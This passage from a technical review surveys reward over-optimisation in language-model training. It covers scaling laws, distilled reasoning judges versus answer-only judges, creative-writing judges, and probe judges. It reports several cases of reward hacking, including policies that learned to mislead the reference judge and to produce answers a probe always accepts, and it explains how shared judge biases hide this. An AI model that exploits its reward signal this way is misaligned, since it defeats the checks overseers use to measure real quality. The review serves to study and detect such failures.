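Here $\alpha$ describes how fast the policy improves at first, and $\beta$ how fast the small judge's errors cancel that improvement. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for all the small judges, and $\beta$ was lower for larger ones. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.25 raises the peak reference score from 3.1 to 5.0.

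Random noise in the small judge can't alone produce such a peak. Suppose its score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of the quality. Each extra point of score then corresponds to 0.8 points of quality on average, so quality keeps rising, but more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues think the fall after the peak comes mainly from answers unlike those in the small judge's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, for example, the judge may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping.

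In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for drifting from the starting policy had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the trade-off. Fresh labels should help more. By their formula, which they didn't test for this case, training a new small judge $k$ times along the way raises the final reference score by $\beta d \log k$ if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same each time. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $d = 10$, four rounds would raise the score from 3.1 to 7.3.

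The number of labels also limits how far a policy can safely go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter reference judge and up to 300,000 labelled pairs. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of labelled pairs and $K$ the KL divergence the policy may use. Going from 10,000 pairs to 100,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 3.0 to 3.4. The logarithm has a simple source. $M$ pairs contain at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution lies only about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. The formula also suggests how far to train, since letting $K$ grow much beyond $\log M$ brings no further gain and risks exploiting the judge. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted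 answers instead of running reinforcement learning, so the law may not carry over to GRPO.

Methods that skip the reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's choices are the reference. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

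The design has a blind spot, which a formula from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes easy to see. It splits a judge's score into three parts:

$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

The first part is true quality, the second is the judge's bias and the third is noise. Reward hacking means training raises the average bias $B$. Suppose a policy picks up a habit that makes its stories one point worse but adds three points of bias to the small judge's score, so that score rises by two. If the reference judge doesn't have this bias, its score falls by one and the test exposes the problem. If it has the same bias, its score also rises by two and the test wrongly shows an improvement.

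Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their design does not account for any mismatch between the reference judge's labels and what people want. They also warned that their curves might no longer hold for policies capable enough to manipulate a judge, since the policies they tested were not.

### Reasoning judges distilled from the reference

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to generative judges. This team, from Meta and Yale, is not the one that built DeepSeek-GRM. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose reasoning anyone can read. It scored answers to general chat requests from 0 to 9. The team trained Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scored answers.

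The answer-only judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score immediately. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning along with its scores. GRPO then trained them with the reward

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the judge's score and $s$ the reference judge's. A score that is off by one costs only 0.01, and one that is off by nine costs the whole point. This stage mostly fixed formatting. Malformed judgements fell from between 5% and 10% to under 1%.

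The team then used the judges to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Running a reasoning judge took as many GPUs as training the policy. The reference judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

After training, the two kinds of judge were nearly equal on fixed data but produced very different policies. With answer-only judges, most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while the reference judge's scores rose and then fell. This happened with all three policies and at every judge size. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later. The team tried four strengths of drift penalty with the largest judge, and none prevented the fall.

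The reference judge's scores for policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge was too weak to sustain such a rise. Its policies' scores peaked higher than those of policies trained with the answer-only judge of the same size, but they also declined.

To find out what made the difference, Liu and colleagues varied the judges. In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100.

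| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, distilled, 4B | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, distilled, 8B | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, GRPO only, 4B | 85.1 | Eventually fell |
| Reasoning, GRPO only, 8B | 86.0 | Eventually fell |
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.8 | Eventually fell |
| Answer-only with rubrics, 14B | 89.7 | Eventually fell |

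The judge with the highest agreement failed, and two judges with agreement of 85.9 and 86.0 had opposite results. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that judges with equal loss on held-out pairs withstand optimisation equally well, but that doesn't seem to hold for these judges.

The reasoning judges in the third and fourth rows were trained with GRPO on the reference judge's scores, without access to its reasoning. The reference judge also wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, for each prompt, which the answer-only judge received both during its training and when it scored the policy. The rubrics made the answer-only judge's scores more accurate but didn't stop the policies from exploiting it.

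The amount of reasoning also mattered. The team had gpt-oss-120b reason with low, medium or high effort and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on each kind of reasoning. The low-, medium- and high-effort judges reached agreement of 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, with rationales averaging 43, 200 and 982 tokens. In this experiment, the more accurate judges also produced better policies. Policies trained with the low-effort judge declined most. Those trained with the medium-effort judge did better, especially with Qwen2.5, but on average didn't match those trained with the high-effort judge.

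Pairwise judges showed the same pattern. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge 94.8% of the time, and an answer-only judge agreed 90.0% of the time. The team rewarded each answer by its win rate within the group, which made training about six times slower. The reference judge's scores rose for the policy trained with the reasoning judge and eventually fell for the policy trained with the answer-only judge.

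The team read the policies' answers and found that the best-scoring policies had learned to mislead the reference judge too. The rising scores are therefore poor evidence that these policies improved.

Scores from a different language model don't establish whether the training judge is reliable either. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, judged by GPT-4.1, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.6%, close to DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). The Llama policy trained with the pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts.

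Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning is essential for training a good reasoning judge. But distillation may also copy the reference judge's errors. A policy that exploits a distilled judge would then exploit the reference judge too, and so pass the test. Judges trained without distillation would have more errors that the reference judge doesn't share, and the test can detect policies that exploit those. Both explanations fit the table. The slow rise early in training may well have been real improvement, but the paper has no human ratings to confirm it.

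### Judges of creative writing

Raychev and colleagues used the same design for stories and got nearly the opposite result. Their reference judge is a Qwen3-32B model that they trained on votes from Reddit to pick the better of two stories without writing a rationale. The smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned from its choices. The answer-only judges learned by imitation, and the reasoning judges learned through GRPO with a reward for the right verdict. (The bonus for consistency between the two orders cancelled out.)

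The team trained the policies with online DPO for about 460 steps, saving a sample of each policy's stories every ten steps. The reference judge compared these samples, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size, but in seven of eight settings, training with the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating.

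| Policy size | Judge size | Lead with the answer-only judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. The average lead is 126 points, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. The intervals cover only the uncertainty in the recorded comparisons. Each setting had one training run, so repeating the training could change some of these results.

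Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak ratings, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, the reasoning judge's rating of the policy kept rising between steps 320 and 460, while the reference judge's rating fell from 803 to 501. By then, a policy trained with the same judge model, but before that judge had received any special training, had a rating of 542. Larger policies declined sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130, while the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training.

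Accuracy didn't identify the best version of a single judge, either. During GRPO, the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. The team trained policies with seven versions saved during this training, and a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final, most accurate one. This result also comes from a single experiment.

The main result is only as reliable as the reference judge, and there are reasons to doubt that judge. The team had another model, Qwen3-235B, compare the best stories from two of the settings. It preferred the policy trained with the answer-only judge in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, plus or minus about 11 points). This is inconclusive, but it is well below what the reference judge's ratings would suggest. The Elo leads of 135 and 269 in these settings correspond to win rates of about 69% and 82%, compared with 42.5%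 and 62.5% when Qwen3-235B judged. Part of the advantage may therefore be specific to the reference judge.

High ratings also coincided with repetitive writing. In the setting with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the answer-only run's peak opened with the same line. A judge that compares two stories for one prompt can't detect this, because the repetition only shows across prompts.

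### Reconciling the two studies

Distillation explains part of the disagreement. The reference judge for the stories writes no rationale, so the reasoning judges had none to imitate. Raychev and colleagues tried imitating rationales from an ordinary Qwen3-32B, but accuracy reached only 64.7%, compared with 83.2% for GRPO. They therefore used GRPO alone. In the Meta experiments, the reasoning judges trained with GRPO alone also failed. Both studies found that a reasoning judge that learns only from the reference judge's verdicts can be accurate on fixed data and still train a policy badly.

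This doesn't explain why the answer-only judges did well with stories but failed at every size in the Meta experiments. Several other differences between the studies might explain it.

One is the length of training. The story runs ended after about 460 steps and the Meta runs after up to 1,200, so the story policies may not have had time to exploit their judges fully. There is some evidence for this. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the limit on drift by lowering DPO's $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak rating with an answer-only judge rose from 357 to 1,122, so more optimisation was still helping, at least by the reference judge's standard.

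The training algorithms also differ. Online DPO uses only the judge's choice between two stories, and the program dropped pairs for which that choice changed when the stories were shown in the opposite order. In the Meta experiments with scored answers, GRPO used expected scores and could turn small errors in them into full-sized advantages. These differences could make online DPO harder to exploit, but neither study compares the two algorithms with the same judge. A policy may also find different shortcuts when writing stories than when answering chat requests.

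The reference judges may matter most. In both studies, the best judges were those most like the reference judge. In Meta's study, they were reasoning judges that had been trained to imitate a reasoning model. In the story study, they were answer-only Qwen3 judges trained by imitation, like the reference judge itself. Raychev and colleagues raise the possibility that their judges and reference judge share preferences inherited from Qwen3. If so, each study partly measures how closely a judge's errors match those of the reference judge. Similarity isn't enough on its own, since Meta's smallest distilled judge failed.

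Neither study isolates the effect of reasoning, because in both, the reasoning judges and the answer-only judges went through different kinds of training. A cleaner experiment would train both types of judge with GRPO on the same verdicts and have several unrelated reference judges, or people, rate the policies.

### An accurate judge with nearly constant scores

A judge can also be accurate yet give almost the same score to every answer in a group. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, while looking for judges of science answers that need little compute. Most of their judges are probes, which write no text. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state and estimates the probability that an answer meets one criterion of a rubric. The reward is the weighted average of these probabilities.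 The team also tested an 8-billion-parameter generative judge that writes a yes-or-no verdict for each criterion.

The team used each judge to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. GPT-4o, which had also supplied the probes' training labels, then graded the policy's answers to 100 new questions. Accuracy in the table is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria. The probes' accuracy comes from versions fitted to more labels than the probes used in policy training were.

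| Judge | Accuracy on fixed answers | Policy's score from GPT-4o | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |
| Probe, 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| Probe, 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| Probe, 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| Probe, 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| Generative judge, 8B | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

The policy trained with the most accurate judge was the worst of the five, while the one trained with the least accurate judge was second best. The intervals overlap, so the exact order is uncertain. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe needed 2.3 hours of judging time, compared with 25 hours for the generative judge.

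For each judge, Xie and colleagues examined eight groups of four answers from late in training. The 8-billion-parameter probe scored every answer above 0.95, and the standard deviation within a group averaged 0.0005. That average was 0.032 for the 1.7-billion-parameter probe and 0.102 for the generative judge. The researchers suggest that the larger probe's scores varied too little for GRPO to learn from.

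The mechanism is probably a little different, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns even a spread of 0.0005 into full-sized advantages. The policy may therefore have been learning mostly from noise. Training could also have caused the nearly constant scores. The probe's average score was 1.000, while GPT-4o gave the policy only 0.506 on the test questions, so by that point the policy may have found answers that the probe always accepts.

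Accuracy on fixed answers reveals neither problem. It measures how many criteria the judge gets right across answers of very different quality, whereas GRPO depends on small differences between four answers from the same policy. Developers can test for these problems by having the judge score several of the policy's answers to each prompt, before and during training.

### Human ratings of trained policies

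Xie and colleagues also had members of their team compare 100 pairs of answers by hand, without knowing which came from the untrained policy and which from the policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe. They preferred the trained policy 72 times and the untrained one 6 times, with 13 ties and 9 cases where they were unsure. GPT-4o's scores favoured the trained policy in 80 of the same pairs. In the 72 pairs where both the team's judgements and GPT-4o's scores clearly favoured one answer, they agreed on 69.

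This is good evidence that the training worked, although outside raters would have made it stronger. It doesn't show that the small probe trains better policies than the other judges do, because people didn't rate the other policies.

Comparing policies trained with different judges is harder, because the differences are smaller. When Jia and colleagues had people compare two such policies, most comparisons were ties. In the Chatbot Arena experiment by Frick and colleagues, only 44 rating points separated the best of nine policies from the worst, so users would prefer the best policy to the worst about 56% of the time. Reliably detecting a preference that weak takes around 500 comparisons. Larger differences take fewer comparisons to detect, and 60 were enough in Tian and colleagues' test of video scripts.

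Many papers use a language model to grade the policies instead. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, uses several reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO and compares the resulting policies on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. The policy trained with the paper's own 8-billion-parameter reward model had the highest average win rate. This may reflect better answers, but Meta's Llama policies also scored very well on a version of Arena-Hard despite their flaws. People found those flaws by reading about a hundred of the policies' answers, which takes an afternoon.
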